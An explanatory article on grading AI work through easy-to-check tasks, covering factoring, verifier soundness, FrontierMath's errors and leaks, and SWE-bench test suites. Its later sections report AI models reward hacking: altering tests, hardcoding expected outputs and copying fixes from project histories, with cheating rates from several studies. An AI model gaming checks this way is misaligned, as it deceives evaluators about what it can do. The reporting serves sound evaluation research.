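# Hard-to-Solve, Easy-to-Check Tasks as Measures of Superhuman AI Ability

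## How an evaluator can grade work it could not do

Evaluators usually measure the ability of artificial intelligence (AI) systems by setting them tasks and grading the results, either against an answer key or by reading and judging the work. Both methods fail when the system can do work that the grader cannot. A grader who cannot solve a problem cannot write its answer key, and cannot reliably tell a correct argument from a plausible wrong one by reading it. Such a grader can still use tasks whose answers are hard to find but easy to check.

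### Factoring as a worked example

The number 8,633 is the product of two primes (whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves). A person who knows no faster method can find them by dividing 8,633 by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The first 23 primes leave a remainder, and the 24th, 89, goes in exactly 97 times. An evaluator given the answer "89 and 97" can confirm it with one multiplication, 89 × 97 = 8,633, without knowing how to find the factors.

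As numbers get longer, the time needed to factor them grows much faster than the time needed to check the factors. On his desktop computer, Stamm-Wilbrandt factored a 59-digit number in one second, a 100-digit number in about an hour and a half, and a 110-digit number in nearly 14 hours. Such a machine can multiply the factors back together in a tiny fraction of a second in every case. Factoring RSA-250, a 250-digit number from a list of challenges that began in 1991, is far beyond a desktop. The number is named after the RSA encryption method, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020) announced its two 125-digit factors in *Factorization of RSA-250* and estimated that the computation took roughly 2,700 core-years, the work of one processor core running for 2,700 years. Checking their answer by long multiplication takes 125 × 125 = 15,625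 single-digit multiplications, plus the additions. A computer finishes these in well under a thousandth of a second, so the search took more than eighty trillion times as much processor time as the check.

An evaluator can also check an answer without knowing where it came from, though the check does not show who or what found it. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, posted a 130-digit number online with the words "divides RSA-260". Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explained that one division was enough to confirm the claim, but could only guess that Lu had tried primes at random, seemingly without AI. Lu's own technical account, reported in Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), was quite different. He had run an established algorithm, the number field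 sieve, for about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time at a cost of some $414,000, and AI coding agents had helped to write and tune the software.

This kind of check requires a submitted answer. CoinGape's *Anthropic's Claude-Found Cryptography Breakthrough Won't Affect RSA, Says Nadim Kobeissi* reports that by November 2026 Steve Weis, a security engineer at the AI company Anthropic, had used the company's model Claude to factor an even larger number, of 896 binary digits (270 decimal digits). Rumours then spread that an AI laboratory had broken RSA keys of 2,048 binary digits, a size in common use. Nobody who repeated the rumour offered a factor, so outsiders could not check the claim by division and had to rely on experts. Martin (2026) called the claims false in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

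### Verifiers and their errors

The multiplication in these examples is a *verifier*, a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed solution. A script, a suite of software tests, a proof checker or a laboratory experiment can also be a verifier. A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong solution, and *complete* if it never rejects a right one.

A verifier can easily have one property without the other. RSA-250 ends in the digits 937 and its factors end in 367 and 711; since 367 × 711 = 260,937, the last three digits agree. A verifier that checked only those digits would be complete, because the true factors pass, but badly unsound, because the bare numbers 367 and 711 also pass. A verifier that did the whole multiplication but rejected the factors when the larger came first would be sound but incomplete.

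A *false pass* is a wrong or inadmissible solution that the verifier accepts. Even a verifier that checks factors by full multiplication can allow one, since it would accept 1 × 8,633 as a factorization of 8,633, which is correct but useless. Requiring both factors to exceed 1 removes the loophole, but the person who writes the verifier has to think of that rule.

For less exact verifiers, researchers measure soundness and completeness as rates. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the true positive rate, which is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, and the true negative rate, which is the share of incorrect responses that it rejects. A complete verifier has a true positive rate of 1, and a sound one has a true negative rate of 1.

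Zhou and colleagues used these rates to study language models that verify solutions by reading them. Fifteen models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and each then judged solutions from all fifteen without seeing the correct answers. The judges accepted fewer of the right solutions as the problems got harder, and caught fewer of the wrong ones as the solvers got stronger. The models are small or old by the standards of 2026, and more capable judges generally did better, but both trends make it harder to evaluate a strong solver's work on hard problems.

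*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a more hopeful result on open-ended problems in advanced mathematics. Three models marked each step of their own solutions, and they agreed with human annotators on a larger share of steps than they had got right as solvers. This is a weak test, because a judge that approved every step would agree with the annotators exactly as often as the solver had been right. Beating that figure shows only that the judge rejected more wrong steps than correct ones.

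Soundness matters more as the task gets harder. Suppose a verifier accepts every right solution and one wrong solution in a thousand. If a system is right half the time, 10,000 attempts yield about 5,000 right solutions and five false passes. If the system is right once in 10,000 attempts, they yield one right solution and about ten false passes, so only about one in eleven accepted solutions is right. On very hard tasks, an evaluator would do better with a verifier that rejected half of the right solutions but accepted no wrong ones, even though its scores would understate the system's ability.

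### Where the gap comes from

The *generator-verifier gap* is the difference between the work needed to find a solution and the work needed to check one. As *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out, any verifier can be used to generate solutions, because a solver can propose candidates and test each in turn, as in the search for 89. The gap is therefore the work of searching. Whether a clever method can always avoid the search is the question computer scientists call P versus NP. For factoring, the size of the gap depends on the methods known so far, and it can shrink. Lu estimated that he had cut the resources needed in practice for sieving, the most demanding stage, to about a tenth of what the best publicly known practice requires.

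The phrase has other uses in writing about language models. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes the computational gap from a factual one, the difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list. In both uses, recognizing a right answer need not involve the ability to produce one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) makes this point mathematically for language models whose own output probabilities are used to judge answers. Such a model can become a perfect verifier even if its chance of producing a correct answer grows by no more than a constant factor. If that chance is tiny to begin with, it may still be tiny after the model has learned to recognize a correct answer every time.

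Evaluators can also make work easier to check than to do by preparing in advance. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives competition mathematics and programming as examples. With an answer key, a grader can check a final answer at a glance, and with test cases that cover a program's behaviour well, a grader doesn't need to read the code. Some preparation helps only partly. A list of famous Dutch footballers speeds up the grading of a question that asks for any Dutch footballer, but the grader must still look up a name that is not on it.

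Writing an answer key normally requires solving the problem, but a setter can avoid this by building the problem backwards from its solution. The mathematical consultant John D. Cook, in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, describes choosing two 1,000-digit primes, multiplying them and asking someone else to recover them from the product. The setter then knows the answer to a problem they could not have solved. Other solutions can be checked without a key. For example, anyone can substitute a proposed solution into a differential equation and see whether the equation holds. When an answer is hard to check on its own, the solver can sometimes attach a *certificate*, extra data that lets a verifier confirm the claim quickly. Cook's examples include certificates that a large number is prime.

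Many tasks are about as hard to check as to solve. Wei's example is adding two 900-digit numbers, where the grader has to work through the same columns of digits as the solver. Other tasks are harder to check than to solve. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but it takes years to find out whether the diet is good for people in general, and an essay may take longer to fact-check than to write. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) offers one reason why checking can be harder. When a task has many right answers, a solver has to produce only one of them, while a verifier has to judge any submitted answer correctly, including borderline ones.

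Much of the work people want from AI systems, such as research plans or policy advice, is probably hard to check, like the diet and the essay. An evaluator who cares about that work but scores checkable tasks is using a *proxy*, a task set whose score serves as evidence of a wider ability that nobody has measured directly. Factoring records would be a poor proxy for general mathematical ability, because much of the RSA-260 result came from hardware and tuning a known algorithm. Whether gains on better-chosen tasks carry over to unchecked work is an empirical question.

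### Why checkable tests wear out

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train an AI system on:

1. Objective truth: people agree on which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalability: the verifier can handle many solutions at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the verifier can rank solutions to the same problem, and does not merely pass or fail them.

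From these he draws "verifier's law": the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He has in mind reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which developers have a model attempt tasks and reward the outputs that an automatic verifier accepts. If the verifier is accurate and can check many outputs quickly and in parallel, developers can run many training steps, each with a lot of information for the model to learn from.

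"Law" is a strong word for this, because verifiability has no unit of measurement and so nothing can be strictly proportional to it. Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) are easy to verify and have so far been solved. He also remarks that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, which means the record contains few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. Factoring fits the law poorly too. It fully has the first four properties, yet some numbers on the RSA list were still unfactored 35 years after its publication. A number close to the true factor gets no credit and gives no hint about where to look next. Wei contrasts such pass-or-fail tasks with problems like fitting eleven hexagons of unit size into the smallest possible outer hexagon, where every improvement is measurable. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that works by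 guided guess-and-check, made progress on that problem. The fifth property may therefore matter more than its place at the end of the list suggests.

Even if the law is only a rough tendency, it creates a problem for evaluators. A test with the clear, fast, scalable and accurate grading they want is also a ready-made training environment. Developers can train on its tasks or on close imitations of them, which raises scores. The test soon becomes less useful as a measure, and by then a high score may reflect practice on that type of task more than any wider ability.

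A generator in training can also learn to exploit flaws in its verifier. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) requires a verifier to be sound, use few resources and be robust under optimization, meaning that a generator trained against it cannot systematically collect rewards for false claims. In a simulation that picked the best of 4,096 candidates, a verifier whose scores had a 0.5 correlation with true quality produced about half the improvement of a sound one. Training against an imperfect judge can have worse results. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2023), which the paper cites, a learned judge's score kept rising while real quality peaked and then fell. The paper holds that verifiers with all three properties exist today only for formal proofs, program execution and the rules of games. Running a program, however, shows exactly what it does only on the inputs tried.

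### Kinds of verifier

Every verifier checks only part of what an evaluator wants to know, and someone has to judge the rest. For example, *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* (Rousseau, 2026), an unreviewed preprint on the theory of factoring, has a proof that runs to about 35,000 lines of Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which a small program checks every step. A human reader has to check only the 13 lines that state the theorem, but Lean cannot check whether those lines mean what the reader thinks they mean.

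The costs below are rough orders of magnitude for one solution. Writing the key or the tests, or building the apparatus, comes on top.

| Kind of verifier | What it checks | Order of cost | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Whether the final answer matches a stored one | Under a second | The reasoning behind the answer; errors in the key |
| Test suite | Whether a program behaves as required on chosen inputs | Seconds to hours | All other inputs; the clarity and security of the code |
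| Contest judge | Whether a program gives the right output on hidden tests within limits of time and memory | Seconds to minutes | Inputs outside the tests; usefulness beyond the contest |
| Proof checker | Whether every step of a formal proof follows from the rules | Seconds to hours, plus a human reading of the statement | Whether the formal statement says what the mathematician meant |
| Construction verifier | Whether a proposed object satisfies all the stated constraints | Usually seconds or less | Whether a better object exists; how the solver found this one |
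| Record table | Whether a solution's score beats the best published one | A lookup, after scoring the solution | How hard anyone had tried before; how far the record is from the best possible |
| Simulation | How a design behaves in a computer model | Minutes to weeks | Whether the model matches the real world |
| Laboratory experiment | How the real thing behaves under the conditions of the experiment | Days to years | Other conditions; effects that appear later; chance results |

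## Mathematics problems with one checkable answer

Mathematicians usually report a result as a proof, which another mathematician has to read. Problem setters who want a script to grade the answers ask instead for a number, matrix or formula that a solver is unlikely to get right without doing the underlying mathematics.

For example, the number of ways to cover a board 2 squares high and *n* squares long with dominoes is the sum of the numbers for the boards one and two columns shorter, because every covering ends in either one upright domino or two flat ones. A simple script can't grade a written proof of that rule, so the setter asks how many coverings a 2 × 50 board has. The answer is 20,365,011,074, and the script only has to check that the submitted number matches. A solver is unlikely to guess an eleven-digit number by chance, but could count the coverings of the first five boards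 by hand, notice that 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 are Fibonacci numbers, and continue the pattern to the 50th term without proving the rule.

Whole numbers are the easiest answers to compare. Formulas need more care because the same number can be written in different ways. For example, √(3 + 2√2) equals 1 + √2, so a script that compared only the text would reject a right answer. The script has to simplify both expressions with computer algebra before comparing them. If a problem has many right answers, as when it asks for any network of points and lines with certain properties, the setter writes a program that tests for those properties.

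### How FrontierMath works

The non-profit Epoch AI built FrontierMath Tiers 1–4 to extend this format to research level. According to systems-analysis.ru's *FrontierMath*, a summary of the 2024 paper by Elliot Glazer and colleagues that introduced the benchmark, more than 60 mathematicians from over a dozen countries wrote new problems for it. Each author supplied the answer, a detailed solution and, where needed, a checking program that would normally run in under a minute. Another mathematician then reviewed the problem blind. As a rule of thumb, a solver who had not done most of the mathematical work should have less than about a 1% chance of guessing the answer.

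Tier 1 problems are at the level of hard undergraduate work or olympiads (competitions for school students) and take a strong mathematician several hours. Tier 2 problems are graduate-level and take a specialist a day or more, and Tier 3 problems resemble a small research project of several days. Epoch added Tier 4 in 2025. The people who wrote its problems, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, spent some weeks on a short research project in their own field, then condensed the result into a question with a checkable answer, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI explains in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

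In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model receives a problem and the type of answer expected. It can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short Python function that returns the answer within 30 seconds. It may use up to a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), but must submit an answer once it reaches 660,000. It earns one point for a right answer and none for a wrong or missing one.

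These conditions affect the scores a good deal. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its model o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath with Python, while Epoch measured 11%. Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, attributed OpenAI's results to much longer reasoning than ordinary users could get. In November 2025 Epoch raised its token limit tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

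### The arithmetic of luck

The expected number of lucky passes is the number of problems, times the number of attempts at each, times the chance that one guess is right. For example, Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ten times on the 48 Tier 4 problems that it kept private at the time, and counted a problem as solved if any run got it right. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the result as 38%, or 18 problems. A system that only guessed, with a 1% chance of being right each time, would average 48 × 10 × 0.01 = 4.8 lucky passes. Because more than one pass can fall on the same problem, it would solve about 4.6 different problems on average, which is too few for luck to explain a score of 18.

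Luck can explain low scores more easily than high ones. When Tier 4 opened, AI systems had solved three of its problems across all their runs. If ten models each ran once with a 1% chance of guessing each answer, they would average 4.8 correct answers in total. But 1% is an upper limit, and an answer like the eleven-digit number above is far harder to guess.

Some problems are easier to guess than the limit allows. According to systems-analysis.ru, reviewers judged two problems too easy to guess in a second review of 35. A contributor commenting on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay from early 2025, thought that guessability varied greatly between problems because some authors had taken the rule more seriously than others. Repeated attempts make such problems much weaker tests. If each guess has a 10% chance of being right, ten independent guesses have a 65% chance of including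 a right one.

Repeated attempts also raise scores for reasons other than luck, since a model may find a real solution in one run and miss it in the next. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* counts eight different problems solved in total. Across the whole benchmark, the best single run as of October 2025 had solved 29% of the problems, while Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) found that 57% had been solved at least once by some model. Without the number of attempts, a reader cannot tell whether a score comes from a single run or counts every problem solved at least once.

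### From 5% to 97.6%

The best score on Tier 4 at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to 量子位. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, or three of 48 problems, and zero for most leading models. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%. In May 2026 the record was 48%. AgentWiki's *Frontier Math* credits it to an "AI co-mathematician", a system that coordinates AI agents on a problem, and gives 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro working alone.

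Epoch then corrected the problems, so scores after June 2026 are for a different set. The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems, of which two are public and the other 41 count towards the score. Each of the 41 is worth 2.4 percentage points. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which is consistent with 40 correct answers out of 41. Sources disagree on whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8% or 90.2%, a difference of one problem (36 or 37 correct).

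Epoch called the tier saturated that month because AI systems had by then solved every problem at least once, with Astra solving the last one. This is a weaker standard than one system solving every problem in a single run, but it means the tier has little room left to distinguish the strongest models.

A perfect score could show more breadth and speed than any one person has, but it would not show that a system can do mathematics beyond human reach, because the problem writers already knew the answers. Epoch's only human comparison is rough. About 40 strong mathematics students and experts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in eight teams with internet access, spent four and a half hours on 23 problems from Tiers 1–3. The average team solved about 19%, and the teams together solved about 35%. None of the problems came from Tier 4, and the harder problems are meant to take much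 longer than a few hours.

Greg Burnham of Epoch argued in May 2026 that new reasoning benchmarks would have to give up at least one of four properties: being text-only, short, easy to grade, or in a field where human experts still outperform AI. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists his article alongside Epoch's newer work, which includes a collection of unsolved problems.

### Errors in the answer key

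In its June 2026 update, Epoch addressed errors in 147 of the original 350 FrontierMath problems (42%). It corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. Some errors were in the answers, and others were in the wording of a problem or in the program that graded it.

Errors had turned up earlier. The second review of 35 problems had found two wrong answers and six missing assumptions. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that five minutes were enough to see that the first public sample problem, which had been online for four months, made no sense as written. The problem's author agreed that a formula was wrong but thought models had basically understood the intended meaning. In January 2026 Epoch found that a faulty grader had rejected right answers from five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. It also found that several models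 had correctly solved a public problem as worded, and that the wording needed fixing.

The full audit began after OpenAI found more errors than it had expected while testing its models. Epoch used two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to look for suspect problems. On 11 May Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that the search had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of these errors were real. Mathematicians then checked the problems one by one. This is a sensible way to find errors in very hard problems, but if an author and both models had made the same mistake, neither model would have had a reason to flag the problem.

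Errors in the answer key lower scores most when solvers are good. If faulty problems never earned a point, a perfect solver would have scored 62% on the original Tier 4, where 19 of the 50 problems needed correction or removal. A system able to solve 5% of the problems would have scored about 3%, losing two points, while one able to solve 97.6% would have scored about 61%, losing 37. This is a worst case, since some faulty problems still had usable answers. Even so, part of the jump from 48% in May to 97.6% in September may have come from Epoch's repairs.

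When scores are near the maximum, even one wrong answer in the key can make them misleading. If the corrected set had one, a solver that made no mistakes would score 40 out of 41, the same score as Astra, and a weaker system that repeated the mistake of the problem's author could score higher. A wrong key probably doesn't explain Astra's missing point, because every problem in the tier has at least one AI solution that matches the key, and a solver would be unlikely to reach the same wrong answer independently.

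### Right answers by other routes

A correct answer earns the same point whether it comes from a complete derivation or a lucky extrapolation. At launch, AI systems had solved three Tier 4 problems, each time using correct but insufficiently justified assumptions, much like the solver who continues the domino pattern. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, wrote the last problem to be solved. He reported that AI systems had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own. His reading of the solution is much better evidence of mathematical understanding than the point the solution scored, but such a reading takes an expert's time for each problem.

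Models can also find shortcuts in the published literature. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, and in Epoch's preliminary analysis it appeared to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known of the preprint, and so had overestimated how hard the problem would be for anyone who knew the literature. Epoch allows models to look up mathematical papers, so the solution was fair.

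The format may also favour certain kinds of problem. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that in competitions with numerical answers, the main idea is often familiar and the difficulty lies in calculating correctly. Its author, an International Mathematical Olympiad silver medallist, had helped select problems for such competitions and found it surprisingly hard to make them creative. The author also tried o3-mini on school competition problems that required proofs and thought that, despite its FrontierMath score, it did somewhat worse than the author had in ninth grade. These tests were informal and gave an early 2025 model less reasoning time than OpenAI had. Astra's solution to Pantone's problem also suggests that newer models rely less on calculation alone.

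### Leaks and OpenAI's access

A problem can't test a model's ability if the model has already seen the answer. Epoch keeps nearly all the problems private, but to test a model it has to send them to whoever runs the model. For data security, Epoch tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 through Fireworks, a separate hosting company.

OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to much of it, so it did not need a leak to see many of the problems. In December 2024, it announced that its model o3 had scored 25.2%, against about 2% for earlier models. Most of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know at the time that OpenAI was involved. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, citing a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that most of them had expected only Epoch to use their work.

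Epoch AI replied in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the questions and solutions for all but 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch was free to test any company's models and publish the results. It had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch accepted that it should have been more open with contributors, and promised to tell future ones about funding and access before they took part.

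The held-out problems allow a partial test of whether access helped. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the 53 whose solutions it did not. Epoch found no statistically significant difference, but there were so few held-out problems that the true effect of access could be anything from a disadvantage of about 5 percentage points to an advantage of about 25. On Tier 4, the model did better on the held-out problems, solving 55% of the 20 that OpenAI could not see, compared with 25% of the 28 that it could.

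Astra's score gives stronger evidence. The correction removed seven of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, so at least 13 of the 20 held-out ones remain, assuming Epoch kept the same division. If Astra missed only one problem in the tier, it solved at least 12 held-out problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have. Claude Fable 5 also scored close to 90%, and Anthropic had no such access.

OpenAI could still have benefited from practising on the problems it did have. A comparison with held-out problems might not reveal this, because the practice could raise scores on both groups.

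## Programs judged by test suites

Two correct programs for the same job can look nothing alike, so evaluators can't grade code by comparing it with a stored answer. They usually run the program on chosen inputs and check what it does.

### From bug report to verdict

SWE-bench (2023) uses this method to grade AI systems on tasks from 12 open-source projects written in Python. In such projects, a user describes a bug or a missing feature in an *issue*, and a developer responds with a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code that usually includes new tests.

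OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The model receives the issue and a copy of the code from just before the developer's fix, and must write its own fix, called a *patch*, without seeing the tests. The evaluator then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the patch resolves the issue. The other passes on the old code and should still pass, showing that the patch has not broken anything else. The model succeeds only if every test passes.

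Evaluators normally run each task in a container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the code and the libraries it needs. Isolation makes runs easier to repeat, but a test can still fail because of the operating system or the version of Python. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and released 500 with clearer descriptions and fairer tests as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses the 484 of these that Epoch has validated on its own machines. SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, has 731 public tasks in four programming languages.

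### What a finite set of tests leaves out

Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers, and a model submits a program with one working line, `return sorted(set(numbers))`. In Python, `set` discards repeated values and `sorted` puts the rest in order. The program turns [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3] and returns [5] and the empty list unchanged, so it would pass a suite of those three tests. Adding a test with the list [2, 1, 2] would reveal the error, because the program returns [1, 2] instead of [1, 2, 2].

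Programmers often judge a suite by its *coverage*, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. Testing only the list [3, 1, 2] gives this program 100% coverage, since there is only one line to run. Coverage can reveal lines that no test has run, but a line that works on one input can still go wrong on another.

Tests can prove a program correct only by trying every input, which is rarely possible. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

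### Wrong code that passes

Developers write the tests in a pull request to check their own fix, and don't usually try to rule out every incorrect fix. For example, the mathematics library SymPy had a bug that sometimes made it reject ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates. One AI tool's patch switched off the check in those cases, so the library accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. The patch passed because no test included such a point.

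Wang, Pradel and Liu found this patch while studying three AI coding tools for *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025). SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer changed in the pull request. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They also had a language model write tests to find differences in behavior between each patch and the developer's fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. Because a patch can behave differently and still be correct, they examined 77 of these by hand and found 28.6% certainly incorrect. Overall, they estimated that about 11% of passing patches were wrong, which raised the tools' scores by roughly six percentage points.

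*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found more errors with a more aggressive search. It used GPT-5 to write stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and re-scored 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 systems on the benchmark's leaderboard. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and its rank fell from first to fifth. In one task, the original test tried only passwords stored as text, so it passed 25 patches that fail on a password stored as a number.

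The researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 where the new tests were too strict because they required details of the developer's own fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the results above. Even with the 53 tasks left out, the new tests rejected 1,683 patches, or 15%. Tests from the earlier *UTBoost* (2025) rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. The number of false passes that researchers find therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly they test the patches.

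Harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. On a sample of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, Yu and colleagues lowered the average score by 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

### Right code that fails

Tests can also be too strict. In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any faults they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in at least 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

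In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the description did not mention, so a model that chose another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description had left out. In one of these tasks, the developer had fixed three bugs in a single pull request, and the tests covered all three even though the description covered only one.

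The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed. But the 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the full 500, so a solver that always wrote correct code but had no inside knowledge of the tests might score no more than about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

Models had some inside knowledge because the projects are public and AI developers train on public code. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required an option called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed it remembered the option from the project's release notes. A model that remembers the answer can pass such a task while one that works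 correctly from the description fails.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed that 200 of these were broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a panel of five engineers per task put the number at 249 (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. This range doesn't include tasks that are broken because they are too easy to pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little.

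By then the top score on Pro was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so the top model must have passed at least 105 broken ones, even if it solved every sound one. Weak tests could explain about 69 of these passes. For the other 36 or more, the model must have met strict or unstated requirements in some other way, such as through a good guess, memory or copying.

### Passing without doing the task

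*Reward hacking* means passing the verifier without doing the intended task. A model may change the tests, write code that returns the expected outputs only for the tested inputs, or look up the original fix. Models could easily copy the fix in some SWE-bench Pro tasks because the project's stored history still contained it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings after finding copied solutions.

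An evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether a model passed a test suite honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) therefore altered tests to contradict the task description, for example by changing an expected output from 4 to 5. The models could see the tests but were told to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any pass had to involve a shortcut. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value, but only 2.9% of short programming problems altered in the same way.

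On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% of the time when instructed to stop and explain any faulty test. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, giving it the option to hand the problem to a human cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9%. Models can also cheat when an honest solution is possible. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found reward hacking in 57% of runs on average, with individual agents ranging from 21% to 76%.

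*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined how many passes on ordinary benchmarks are dishonest, which such experiments do not show. It used language models to read the records of 3,810 passing runs, and counted a violation only where the record showed that the model had knowingly taken a shortcut that affected its grade. On 49 SWE-bench Pro tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 and the newer Claude Fable 5 had both passed, it found violations on 24% for Opus 4.7 and 73% for Fable 5. For OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the next releases, the rate fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra.

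Most of the fall came from fewer models copying fixes out of project histories. The models' behaviour may have changed, but the researchers had not given every model the same access to those histories or to the internet, so some newer models may have had less opportunity to copy. The rates also vary by benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which consists of tasks in a command-line environment, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 13%.

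Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models 20 hard tasks without the later project history or internet access that could have revealed the fix. Nearly every model still searched for it, mostly on the hardest tasks. Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, had found more cheating on tasks whose original versions were easier. The two results are compatible if the shortcuts require different skills. A stuck model can search for an answer without understanding the code, but it may need some understanding of a large project to satisfy a contradictory test.

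An easier measure compares results on tests that the model can see with results on tests that it can't. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) did this for 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden ones combined them. Every frontier agent did nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but gaps remained on the hidden ones, and smaller models had larger gaps. *SpecBench* treats the gap as a measure of reward hacking. However, *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking. The faulty sorting program would show the same gap if its author had forgotten about repeated numbers.

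### How to score a run that cheated

An evaluator who finds a dishonest pass still has to decide how to count it. In June 2026, this decision changed one estimate by a factor of more than 20. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measured GPT-5.6 Sol's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

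| How METR counted a cheating run | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (run discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

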